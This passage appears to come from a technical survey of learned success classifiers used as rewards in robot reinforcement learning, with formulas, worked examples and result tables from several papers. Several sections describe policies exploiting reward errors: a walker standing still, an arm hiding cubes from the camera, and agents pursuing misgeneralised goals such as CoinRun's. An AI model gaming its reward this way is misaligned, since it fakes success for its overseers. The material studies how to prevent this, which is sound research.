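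If the classifier learns too fast, the reward becomes sparse again. Sharma and colleagues point out that distinguishing the robot's early images from goal images is much easier than reaching the goal. They slow the classifier down by updating it less often than the policy. They also use mixup, random shifts and crops of the images, and spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input.

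Having too few goal examples can cause overfitting because balanced batches repeat each one many times. With 80 photographs and 19,000 stored robot images, the algorithm draws each photograph about 240 times as often as each robot image. A large network can then memorise the photographs and reject everything else, including new successes. It may use any detail that separates the two sets. If a person moved the arm out of the way before taking the photographs, a visible arm is enough to identify every robot image, and shelving the book correctly doesn't raise the reward. Singh and colleagues write that VICE sometimes needs several thousand goal examples to avoid overfitting.

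Despite these problems, VICE can work on a real robot. Sharma and colleagues built it into MEDAL++, a system in which one policy does a task and another undoes it, so the robot can practise with little help. A person first gave 50 demonstrations of doing each task and 50 of undoing it. The last few states of each demonstration of doing the task served as goal examples. The robot then practised for 10 to 30 hours per task.

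| Task | Imitation of the demonstrations | After practice with MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, new starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The gains are large, but the comparison is with imitation, not a frozen classifier, so it doesn't show how much the retraining contributed. The figures are for the best saved version of each policy over 50 trials, which makes both columns somewhat optimistic. In simulation, Sharma and colleagues also replaced the VICE reward with the true one. The learned reward performed nearly as well as the true one but depended more on the demonstrations, perhaps because its signal was noisier.

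### Treating the robot's states as unlabelled

Successful states get labelled wrongly because everything the robot does is assumed to be a failure. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) instead treat the robot's experience as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and estimate what the loss would be if they were labelled correctly.

Call the goal examples P, the robot's unlabelled states U, and the failures among them N. Let η be the share of successes in U. L₁ is the average loss for a set of states if their correct label is 1, and L₀ is the average loss if it is 0. An ordinary classifier with sorted data would minimise

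η L₁(P) + (1 − η) L₀(N).

Nobody has separated N from U, but if the robot's successes look like the goal examples, U consists of a share η of states like P and a share 1 − η of states like N. Therefore

(1 − η) L₀(N) = L₀(U) − η L₀(P).

The right-hand side penalises the classifier for accepting any of the robot's states, then subtracts the part of that penalty that came from real successes, as estimated from the goal examples.

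Suppose 30% of the robot's states are successes, and the classifier outputs 0.9 for successes and 0.1 for failures. Labelling all the robot's states as negative gives L₀(U) = 0.3 × 2.30 + 0.7 × 0.105 = 0.764. The correction subtracts 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.691, which leaves 0.074, the penalty for the real failures alone.

With a large network, this subtraction can go wrong. If the network memorises the goal examples and outputs almost exactly 1 for them, L₀(P) becomes enormous, and the estimated penalty for failures turns negative, which a real penalty can't be. Training could lower the total loss without limit in this way. Xu and Denil therefore use a version with a floor:

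η L₁(P) + max(−β, L₀(U) − η L₀(P)),

where β is zero or a small positive number that allows for random variation between batches.

The best output under the corrected loss is η p_pos(s)/p_π(s), capped at 1. If the robot uses both slots equally and succeeds in 30% of its states, each slot makes up 15% of its experience. The corrected output for both is then 0.3 × 0.5/0.15 = 1, compared with 0.77 under VICE. If all the successes are in the left slot, the corrected output there is 0.5 × 0.3/0.3 = 0.5, because the successes are no longer split between the slots as the examples are. The correction therefore removes the penalty for succeeding often, but the robot still gets a higher reward for switching to the other slot.

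The method also requires a value for η, which is unknown and rises as the policy improves. Xu and Denil chose a constant value by hand. In a simulated task where an arm lifts a banana-shaped object, 0.5 worked best, while the classifier rejected nearly everything when η was low and accepted nearly everything when it was high.

### Rewards that are too low and too high

Xu and Denil use the same loss to address both underestimated and overestimated rewards. Underestimated rewards occur in adversarial imitation, where the classifier compares the robot's states with those from full demonstrations. As the robot improves, its states become harder to distinguish from the expert's, so the classifier relies on irrelevant details to separate them.

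On the lifting task, the ordinary classifier continued to accept the demonstrations in its training data but accepted fewer and fewer unseen ones over time. With the corrected loss, the classifier accepted both kinds throughout, and it accepted more of the robot's attempts as the robot improved. The resulting policy learned faster and reached nearly expert performance. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, the corrected method did much better than the ordinary one but stayed below the expert.

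A frozen reward model can overestimate rewards for states unlike its training data. In Xu and Denil's experiments, a simulated walker held a walking pose without moving and still received a high reward. One arm dropped the object it was supposed to lift while its gripper was out of the camera's view, and another hid all the cubes from the camera.

For this case they train a second classifier, which estimates whether a state resembles those the reward model was trained on. Its positive examples are the reward model's training states, and the robot's experience again serves as the unlabelled data. If the classifier outputs 0.5 or less, the reward becomes zero.

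Treating the robot's experience as negative examples here caused the opposite error, in which the second classifier memorised the training states and suppressed correct rewards. With the corrected loss, policies did about as well on lifting as they did with the true reward, and reached the best possible performance on stacking. Using the lowest prediction of several reward models, another common safeguard, failed on the walker because none of the models was reliable in the new states.

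Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, tested the correction on 8,000 stored attempts per task, about a quarter of them successful. They learned a reward by comparing a small set of demonstrations with the rest, then trained a policy without collecting new data. In a task where a simulated arm slides a block, policies scored 58 when every demonstration state got a reward of 1 and every other state 0. The score rose to 173 with an ordinary regularised classifier, 214 with the corrected loss and 312 with the true reward. In a stacking task, the corresponding scores were 208, 232, 257 and 300. Wrong negative labels therefore do measurable harm, but on the sliding task most of the corrected loss's gain over the fixed rewards was already achieved by the ordinary regularised classifier.

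### Asking a person about the highest-scoring state

A person can tell from an image whether a particular state is a success, information that no correction of the loss can provide. In Singh and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning with active queries* (RAQ), a person makes this judgment at intervals during training.

RAQ begins with an ordinary classifier and uses log p as the reward. After a fixed number of steps, it takes the state with the highest classifier output since the last query and shows the image to a person, who says whether the task is accomplished. It adds the answer to the training data, updates the classifier and continues.

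Methods that choose which examples to have labeled usually pick the most uncertain ones, where the classifier's output is near 0.5. Suppose the robot has visited a false positive with an output of 0.99 and an ambiguous state with an output of 0.5. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.08 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second. Such a method would choose the ambiguous state and leave the false positive unlabeled, even though the policy is learning to reach it.

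Singh and colleagues tried the entropy rule and found that it didn't work well. They aim to eliminate false positives in the states the policy visits, rather than make the classifier accurate everywhere, and only states with high outputs can be false positives. The highest-scoring state is also the most likely to be a real success, and a "yes" is useful too because successes are rare early in training. But RAQ never asks about successes with low outputs, so it can't find false negatives directly.

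RAQ uses very little of the robot's experience. The bookshelf robot took 19,000 steps, and RAQ used labels for only 75 of those states, or 0.4%. VICE uses all of the experience but mislabels some states. The combined method, VICE-RAQ, labels every visited state as negative and adds a state to the goal examples when a person confirms it as a success. If the person says "no", the state simply remains a negative.

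In VICE-RAQ, only the "yes" answers change the training data. They add goal examples, which reduces overfitting, and make the set more like the robot's own successes. Suppose the two-slot example starts with 40 photographs for each slot, and a person confirms 40 successes on the left. Two thirds of the goal examples now show the left slot, so D(left) rises from 0.33 to 0.40 for a policy that always goes there.

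Singh and colleagues also had to make VICE practical for a real robot. The original learns only from the latest attempts, and they say it requires millions of steps. Their version reuses stored experience to train both the policy and the classifier. It also draws an action from the current policy for each goal example, so a person doesn't have to supply one.

They tested all four methods on a real arm, with 80 goal examples per task. The success rates are for 10 trials of each finished policy:

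| Task | Training steps | Queries | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 25,000 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Placing a book on a shelf | 19,000 | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The query counts apply to the two methods that ask for labels. Neither correction is clearly better alone. Queries helped more with the mug, automatic negatives helped more with the book, and only the combination solved every task. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but the difference from the frozen classifier is too large to be explained by chance in the trials. The trials don't show whether a second training run would have ended the same way.

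The simulations give a partial answer. They used five runs per method and started with only 10 goal examples. On the cabinet door, VICE-RAQ succeeded nearly 100% of the time in every run, while VICE and RAQ each failed in some runs. Training was more reliable with both corrections, at least in these three simulated tasks.

The results don't show how often the weaker methods failed through reward hacking. VICE's 0% success rate on the mug task could be due to a false positive, overfitting to 80 photographs or an uninformative reward, but Singh and colleagues do not separate these causes.

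### Who labels what in current systems

The SERL library (Luo et al., 2024) offers VICE as a remedy for classifier exploitation, but its paper does not list VICE as the reward for any of the three tasks. Cable routing and moving an object between bins used ordinary binary classifiers, and the circuit-board task used a hand-written reward. All three policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials.

In HIL-SERL, the successor to SERL, people correct the robot's actions during training, but not the classifier's labels. According to the project's page, they intervene often at first, partly to prevent undesirable behaviour, and less as the policy improves.

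HIL-SERL is still a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, starting each with 20 demonstrations and adding human corrections during training. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library, also includes a version of HIL-SERL, although *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101* mentions many small bugs in it.

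The sources of labels now vary widely:

| System | Who or what provides the labels | What receives a label |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A person who steers the robot into successes and failures | Single images |
| RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)* | An operator pressing one key for success and another for failure, or a check against a fixed target position | Single images or attempts |
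| *WoVR+* | An annotation marking the first success in a recording | Every image in the recording |
| *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* | A vision-language model | Whole attempts |

*WoVR+* (2026) trains policies inside a learned model of the robot's surroundings, with a small frozen classifier for each task or stage. Images from the first marked success onwards are labelled positive, and all others, including every image from failed attempts, are labelled negative. This produces thousands of labels from a few annotations, but the last image before success and the first one after it can look almost the same but get opposite labels. Once the classifier detects a success, the reward stays on for the rest of the attempt, so a single false positive earns as much reward as finishing the task.

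*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) replaces the human labeller on its real robot with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, because collecting varied, labelled failures takes a lot of work. It gives the model 20 images from each attempt and a description of the task, asks for a verdict five times and takes the majority. If each verdict were independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the same misleading view causes the same error in all five verdicts.

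Some systems need no success labels. *TOPReward* (2026) derives a success score from the probabilities that a vision-language model gives to possible answers. On 279 recorded attempts, a random success scored higher than a random failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the trained success detector of *Robometer*. These recordings did not come from a policy trained to maximize the score, so, like any test result, the figure may not hold during such training. In its real-robot experiments, *TOPReward* used the scores to weight recorded examples for imitation, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit scoring errors than trial and error does.

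In *Robometer*'s experiments with reinforcement learning, the reward model also decides when an attempt ends. In single-stage tasks, the basic reward is −1 per step until the model detects success, so a false detection stops the penalties. In the same role, RoboReward often gave the highest rating, 5 out of 5, to a robot handling the wrong object in a cluttered scene. A policy that was supposed to put a toy corn cob into a pot often dropped it elsewhere in the dish rack. *RoboReward* reports that its larger model led to more successful real-robot policies than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards given by a person still worked better.

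## Unseen states as places to explore or to avoid

The designer has to decide what reward the robot should get in states that the goal classifier's training data don't cover, because the data don't constrain the classifier's output there. Sparse rewards are a reason to make this reward high, since a robot that has never shelved the book must reach unfamiliar states to succeed, and a high reward encourages it to explore them. But the false positives that policies exploit are also mostly unfamiliar states, so a low reward would help prevent reward hacking.

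### Fitting the classifier twice

*Conditional normalized maximum likelihood* (CNML) makes a classifier's output depend on how much data there is about a state. To evaluate a state s, the algorithm adds it to the training data with the label 1 and trains the classifier, which gives the weights θ₁. It then repeats the training with the label 0 instead, which gives θ₀. The output is

p(s) = p_θ₁(1 | s) / [ p_θ₁(1 | s) + p_θ₀(0 | s) ].

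Each term measures how well the classifier can fit the added label. Suppose s shows the book in the air, and the data contain hundreds of similar negatives. The classifier can hardly fit the label 1 without misclassifying those negatives, so the first term might be 0.05 and the second almost 1, which gives an output of about 0.05. If s resembles nothing in the data, the classifier can fit either label almost perfectly, so both terms are close to 1 and the output is about 1/2.

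The output has an exact formula when the classifier stores a separate probability for every state. Let G be the number of times s appears among the goal examples, and N the number of times the policy has visited it, with every visit counting as a negative example, as in VICE. With an extra positive copy of s, the best-fitting probability of success is (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). With an extra negative copy, the best-fitting probability of failure is (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the theorem that Li and colleagues prove:

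p = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

| State | G | N | Ordinary classifier, G/(N + G) | CNML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| Visited once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Visited 98 times | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Goal state, not yet reached | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Goal state, reached 98 times | 10 | 98 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

An ordinary classifier's output for a non-goal state drops to 0 after a single visit. With CNML, the output falls gradually, from 1/2 before the first visit to 1/100 after 98 visits. This amounts to *count-based exploration*, in which the robot receives a bonus that shrinks each time it returns to a state.

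The last row shows a drawback. A robot that has succeeded 98 times gets 0.10 for succeeding again and 0.50 for entering a state it has never seen. The goal state earns more than an unseen state only while G is greater than N. As in VICE, this happens because the robot's own successes count as negatives. Li and colleagues limit the problem by training on equal numbers of goal examples and visited states.

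### MURAL against VICE

With a neural network, CNML requires two full training runs for every state the robot enters. Li and colleagues measured this at 15 to 21 seconds per state, or more than four hours for 1,000 steps in a maze. Their algorithm, MURAL, uses *meta-learning* to find initial weights from which a single training step approximates a full run. This reduced the time to about 0.009 seconds per state. The 1,000 maze steps took 39 seconds, compared with 23.5 for an ordinary classifier.

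The tabular formula gives 1/2 to every unseen state, including those that lead away from the goal. A network generalises between states, so its output tends to be higher for unseen states that resemble the goal examples and lower for those that resemble states the robot has already visited. This tends to direct exploration towards the goal.

Li and colleagues tested MURAL in 2021 on seven simulated tasks, with 150 goal examples for each. The tasks were two mazes, three jobs for a robot arm (pushing a puck, opening a door and lifting a ball), a maze for a four-legged robot, and moving an object with a 16-joint hand. Over five runs per task, MURAL outperformed VICE on all seven. It also matched or beat a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance. In the mazes, VICE agents got stuck across a wall from the goal, but with MURAL the reward for staying there shrinks with every visit.

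Novelty alone doesn't explain MURAL's advantage, because VICE with an added bonus for new states did worse. To remove the benefit of generalisation, Li and colleagues divided a maze into a 16 by 16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that neighbouring positions no longer had similar descriptions. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, while VICE did not, but MURAL worked better with the original coordinates. Both the visit counts and the generalisation therefore seem to matter.

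These tests provide little evidence about reward hacking. The classifiers received only a short list of coordinates and joint positions, or just the object's position in the hand task, so a robot can't fool them by covering a camera lens. With camera images, far more states are unfamiliar, and a classifier may mistake some of them for the goal.

### Requiring more confidence

A confidence threshold has the opposite effect. With a cut-off of 0.85, an unseen state that the classifier scores at 1/2 gives no reward, so the robot no longer has a reason to seek it out. Xie and colleagues introduced their threshold because the network's probabilities were not always well calibrated, and chose its value using a separate set of validation tasks.

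The threshold only helps if false positives score lower than real successes. That may be true of ambiguous images, such as the one with the hidden depth, which scored 0.71 with random-movement negatives. It wasn't true of the arm position that Singh's classifier accepted with probability 1.0. A higher threshold also rejects more real successes, which makes the reward sparser.

An *ensemble* of classifiers, each trained from different random initial weights, can sometimes detect a confident error. The classifiers should agree on states that the training data cover but may extrapolate differently elsewhere, so disagreement suggests that a state is unfamiliar. The reward can then be a lower bound, such as the smallest output or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

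Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one formula. They treat the reward r for a state as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can replace its distribution with a less favourable one. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two distributions. The worst case is

r_low = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

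For very large β, this is the mean of the ensemble, and for very small β it is the minimum. If r has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it is μ − σ²/(2β). Changing both minus signs to plus signs gives an optimistic reward,

r_high = β log E[exp(r/β)],

which for a normal distribution is μ + σ²/(2β).

Suppose half the classifiers in an ensemble output 1 for an unfamiliar state and half output 0, while all of them output 0.4 for a familiar one. With β = 0.5, the unfamiliar state gets an optimistic reward of 0.72 and a pessimistic reward of 0.28. The familiar state gets 0.4 under both rules. The robot would therefore prefer the unfamiliar state under the optimistic rule and the familiar one under the pessimistic rule, even though the classifiers and their training data are the same in both cases.

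The next table compares the pessimistic rules for ten classifiers. For a false positive, eight classifiers output 1.0 and two output 0.6. For a real success, all ten output 0.9.

| Rule | False positive | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Mean − variance/(2β), with β = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Worst-case formula, with β = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Only the mean favours the false positive. However, the variance rule can penalise too heavily. With β = 0.01, it gives the false positive −0.36, although no classifier outputs less than 0.6. Hahami and colleagues note this problem and add that small ensembles give poor estimates of variance, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

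All these rules assume that the classifiers make different errors. But the classifiers usually share their training data and architecture, so they may extrapolate in the same way, and then no rule for combining their outputs can reveal the mistake. Suppose each of five classifiers wrongly accepts 10% of a million unfamiliar states. All five accept 100,000 of these states if their errors are identical, and about ten if their errors are independent. Even then, a long search may find one of the ten, and the policy needs only one.

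Ensembles have helped in practice. Hahami and colleagues cite language-model experiments by Coste and colleagues in which pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions but noted that ensemble members can share failure modes. Taking the minimum could even do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. All the members also failed together in Xu and Denil's walker experiment.

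### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses prediction error, rather than disagreement, to measure unfamiliarity. The paper tests the idea on *best-of-N*, in which a language model generates N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is selected. Best-of-N doesn't train a policy, but a larger N makes it more likely to find an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

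Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary answers. Its predictions tend to be worse for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the squared error from the reward. Some exploration methods for robots add a similar error to the reward as a bonus, because the robot can visit an unfamiliar state and learn from it. A fixed reward model doesn't learn from unfamiliar answers, so Yu and colleagues penalise them.

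The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first number in each cell is the best result for any N, and the second is the result for N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

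The penalty reduced the damage from a larger search in all three tests, although the prediction network had seen only answers to GSM8K questions. But in the two tests other than GSM8K, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on this reward model than evidence that the pessimistic reward measures quality. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty demoted a wrong answer that was long and lacked the required format. Yu and colleagues suggest that the missing format probably made it look unfamiliar.

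The larger prediction networks matched the reward model's features more closely but gave lower final accuracy (78.4% and 80.2%) than the simpler ones (81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the larger networks also predicting the features of unusual answers well, which leaves less error to penalise.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a related penalty for training a language model. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features h, and the weights contain an unknown error Δ. The resulting error in the reward satisfies

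|Δᵀh| ≤ √(ΔᵀΣΔ) × √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h),

where Σ describes how much the features vary among the starting model's answers. The first factor is the same for every answer. The second is large for answers with features that rarely vary in the starting model. If two independent features have variances of 1 and 0.01, moving one unit along the second costs ten times as much as moving one unit along the first.

### Staying close to a starting policy

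A KL penalty applies to changes in the policy's behaviour instead of to individual states. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy produces an attempt y, and π(y) the probability under the trained policy. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The second sum is the KL divergence from the starting policy. The larger β is, the more a change in behaviour costs.

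To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It is the starting policy with each attempt's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. This result assumes that the policy can set the probability of every whole attempt, which is true for a language model writing text but not for a robot if chance affects the results of its actions.

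Suppose a robot's starting policy shelves the book in 10% of attempts, reaches a false positive in 0.1% and gets no reward in the rest. Success and the false positive both earn a reward of 1. With β = 0.2, training under the penalty can multiply the weight of both by e⁵, or about 148. Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the robot succeeds in 93.4% of attempts and reaches the false positive in 0.9%. Success is still 100 times as common as the false positive, because the penalty preserves the ratio between attempts with equal rewards.

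The same property is harmful when the starting policy rarely succeeds. If it succeeds once in a million attempts and reaches a false positive once in a thousand, false positives remain 1,000 times as common as successes, whatever β is. With β = 0.2, the robot succeeds in only about 0.013% of attempts. The penalty therefore works best for a policy that is already fairly good, such as one trained to imitate demonstrations.

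It also works less well when the false positive has a much higher reward. In the earlier example, the log-odds reward was 4.1 for a book in the left slot and 13.8 for a state that the classifier wrongly accepted with near certainty. For β = 1, the difference of 9.7 multiplies the false positive's frequency relative to success by about 16,000, so a false positive that was 100 times rarer than success under the starting policy becomes about 160 times more common.

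### Heavy-tailed errors

In some cases, no positive value of β is large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for rewards with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The sum Z in the formula for the best policy is then infinite, so no best policy exists. There are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

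Their proof constructs such policies by making extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose a trained policy raises the share of attempts with a reward above t to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. These attempts alone add at least 10 to the average reward. The table gives the KL divergence for two starting distributions, a heavy-tailed one in which the probability of a reward above t is t⁻³ and another in which it is e⁻ᵗ.

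| t | Share of attempts with a reward above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty almost disappears as the policy moves to rarer and more extreme rewards. In the last row, 99.999% of its attempts follow the starting policy's usual behaviour. If the extreme rewards come from errors and the true reward has no heavy tail, the policy achieves almost the same true reward as before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

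The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the best policy arbitrarily high. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

In tests of two open reward models for language, scores for 16,000 sequences written by a language model looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. One test with random sequences was ambiguous. A direct search found some high-scoring sequences, but they were extremely improbable under the starting model. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a tiny fraction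 of possible sequences.

Goal classifiers can avoid the problem by using a reward with an upper limit, such as the output p, p with a threshold or log p, because such a reward can't have a heavy upper tail. For p, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average reward to √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.0003 allows a gain of at most about 0.012. The log-odds reward has no upper limit, so it could have a heavy upper tail unless it is clipped. Limiting p to 0.999, for example, limits the log-odds to 6.9.

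The limit has to apply to each reward separately, because according to Kwa and colleagues, limiting only the average leaves the problem in place. They also warn that clipping can distort a task in which extreme outcomes matter, such as trading shares. It distorts little in a task with only two outcomes, such as whether or not the book is on the shelf. But a limited reward only rules out this extreme failure. In the example with one success in a million attempts, false positives still dominated even though the reward never exceeded 1.

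### When to explore and when to avoid

Visits to an unseen state correct a classifier's optimism about it if each visit updates the classifier and does no harm. Under the tabular CNML formula, a robot that enters the same unseen non-goal state 98 times collects a total reward of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/99, or about 4.2. If the classifier were frozen at 1/2, the false positive would be permanent, and the robot would collect 49 over the same 98 visits and another 1/2 on every later visit.

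Updating the classifier is not enough if the first visit to a state causes damage. A robot that pushes a glass off a table provides a useful negative example but breaks the glass. Pessimism about unseen states is the better choice in such cases and for frozen classifiers. But it can also stop the robot from finding a solution that nobody anticipated, so it doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards.

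A designer can use both approaches by keeping the reward for exploration separate from the test for success, as Huang and colleagues did with their novelty bonus and stricter reward. The bonus encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar states, while the stricter reward makes those states less likely to count as success. If the bonus fades with repeated visits, the final policy depends mainly on the success reward. The visits must still be safe, and in Crafter this combination was not enough.

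### Asking before the first visit

A person can judge an unfamiliar state before the agent goes there. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called ReQueST, which learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, then uses it to create imaginary attempts. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the labels train an ensemble of reward classifiers. After several rounds, a planning algorithm uses the learned reward to control the agent.

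To choose an attempt τ, ReQueST maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the attempt's probability under the learned model and λ controls how realistic it has to be. The score J takes four forms, each of which produces its own queries:

- High disagreement within the ensemble finds cases that the labels have not settled.
- High predicted reward finds possible false positives.
- Low predicted reward finds possible dangers.
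- High novelty finds behaviour unlike anything a person has labelled.

The queries with high predicted reward resemble those of RAQ, except that RAQ asks about states the robot has already visited.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training but near it in the test. Extrapolating from a few demonstrations, the first reward classifiers rewarded moving up and to the right even beyond the goal. ReQueST's high-reward queries included states from this area, and labeling them corrected the error before the agent could exploit it.

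The final classifiers recognised every unsafe state in the evaluation data, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods used labels only for states from real attempts in the training environment. Their classifiers recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game with images and in a digit-recognition test. Each result comes from three runs.

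The navigation task favoured ReQueST because Reddy and colleagues wrote the movement model by hand and let the queries show any position on the map, including the trap that real training attempts rarely reached. When the test started in the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. Removing only the high-reward queries did not hurt performance, so the experiment also doesn't show that they were essential.

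All the labels came from simulated users with access to the true reward, so the experiments don't measure how well people judge imaginary scenes. In the racing game, unrestricted queries produced incomprehensible images, so Reddy and colleagues had to keep the attempts close to what the learned model predicted. A robot also needs experience to learn such a model, and collecting it by random movement can cause the same accidents that the queries are meant to prevent. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead, or reusing one model for many tasks.

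## When the examples fit more than one goal

A goal classifier can label every training image correctly, handle unusual arm positions correctly, and still reward the wrong result. Suppose every goal photograph shows the same red book on the shelf, and the designer wants the robot to shelve only that book. A classifier that accepts any shelved book labels all these photographs correctly. Its error appears only when someone brings another book into the room.

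### Telling three faults apart

If a robot does the wrong thing after training, its classifier may extrapolate badly or may have learned another goal from ambiguous examples, or its policy may have learned another goal from a correct reward. A test case can identify each fault.

| Fault | Test case | Result that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation error | The arm is in a position missing from the training data, and the book is still on the table | The classifier accepts the image |
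| Ambiguous examples | A blue book is on the shelf, in an otherwise ordinary image | The classifier accepts it, along with any other shelved book |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The empty slot is on the left, although it was always on the right in training | The classifier correctly gives no reward, but the robot still carries the book to the right |

Singh's robot, with its unusual arm position, is an example of extrapolation error, because no reasonable description of its task would count that position as success. When ambiguous examples cause the error, the classifier has learned a reasonable goal that isn't the designer's. The two faults overlap, because an image of a blue book on the shelf is also missing from the training data. But a classifier that has learned "any book" makes the same error with every other book, and a robot that can shelve one book can easily shelve another. The policy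 therefore doesn't need a long search to find the error.

### Why more examples of the same kind don't help

Let A be the goal "the red book is on the shelf" and B the goal "any book is on the shelf". Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after training:

p(A | data) / p(B | data) = [p(data | A) / p(data | B)] × [p(A) / p(B)].

If the red book is the only one in the data, A and B give every image the same label. The fraction in the first bracket is then 1, and the odds do not change, whether there are 80 photographs or 80,000. A network that has learned A also has the same cross-entropy loss as one that has learned B, so the data do not favor either.

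More negatives have the same limitation if they fail under both goals, as a red book on the floor does. A blue book on the shelf succeeds under B but fails under A, so a single image of it labelled "not the goal" is evidence for A. If 5% of labels are wrong, this image multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and a second independent one raises the factor to 361.

This argument would not hold if the photographer had picked books at random from a collection in which half were red, because 80 red books in a row would then be strong evidence that the colour matters. Photographing the only book at hand provides no such evidence, and a classifier's training loss doesn't account for how the photographer chose the books.

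VICE doesn't reliably resolve the ambiguity either. Once the robot has shelved a blue book, VICE labels that state as negative, and since no goal photograph shows it, the classifier's ideal output for it is 0. This is correct if the designer wants only the red book shelved, but wrong if any book will do. RAQ can resolve the ambiguity by asking a person about the blue book.

### When the reward is right and the policy learns another goal

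The same ambiguity can affect a policy even if the reward is correct in every state. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for. The paper's best-known example is CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward.

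During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

A simple success rate can hide that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent trained on 100,000 varied levels, but the coin's placement never varied. When the coin was moved in test levels, the agent got it 59.1% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, since the coin is often on the way. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava, because the agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

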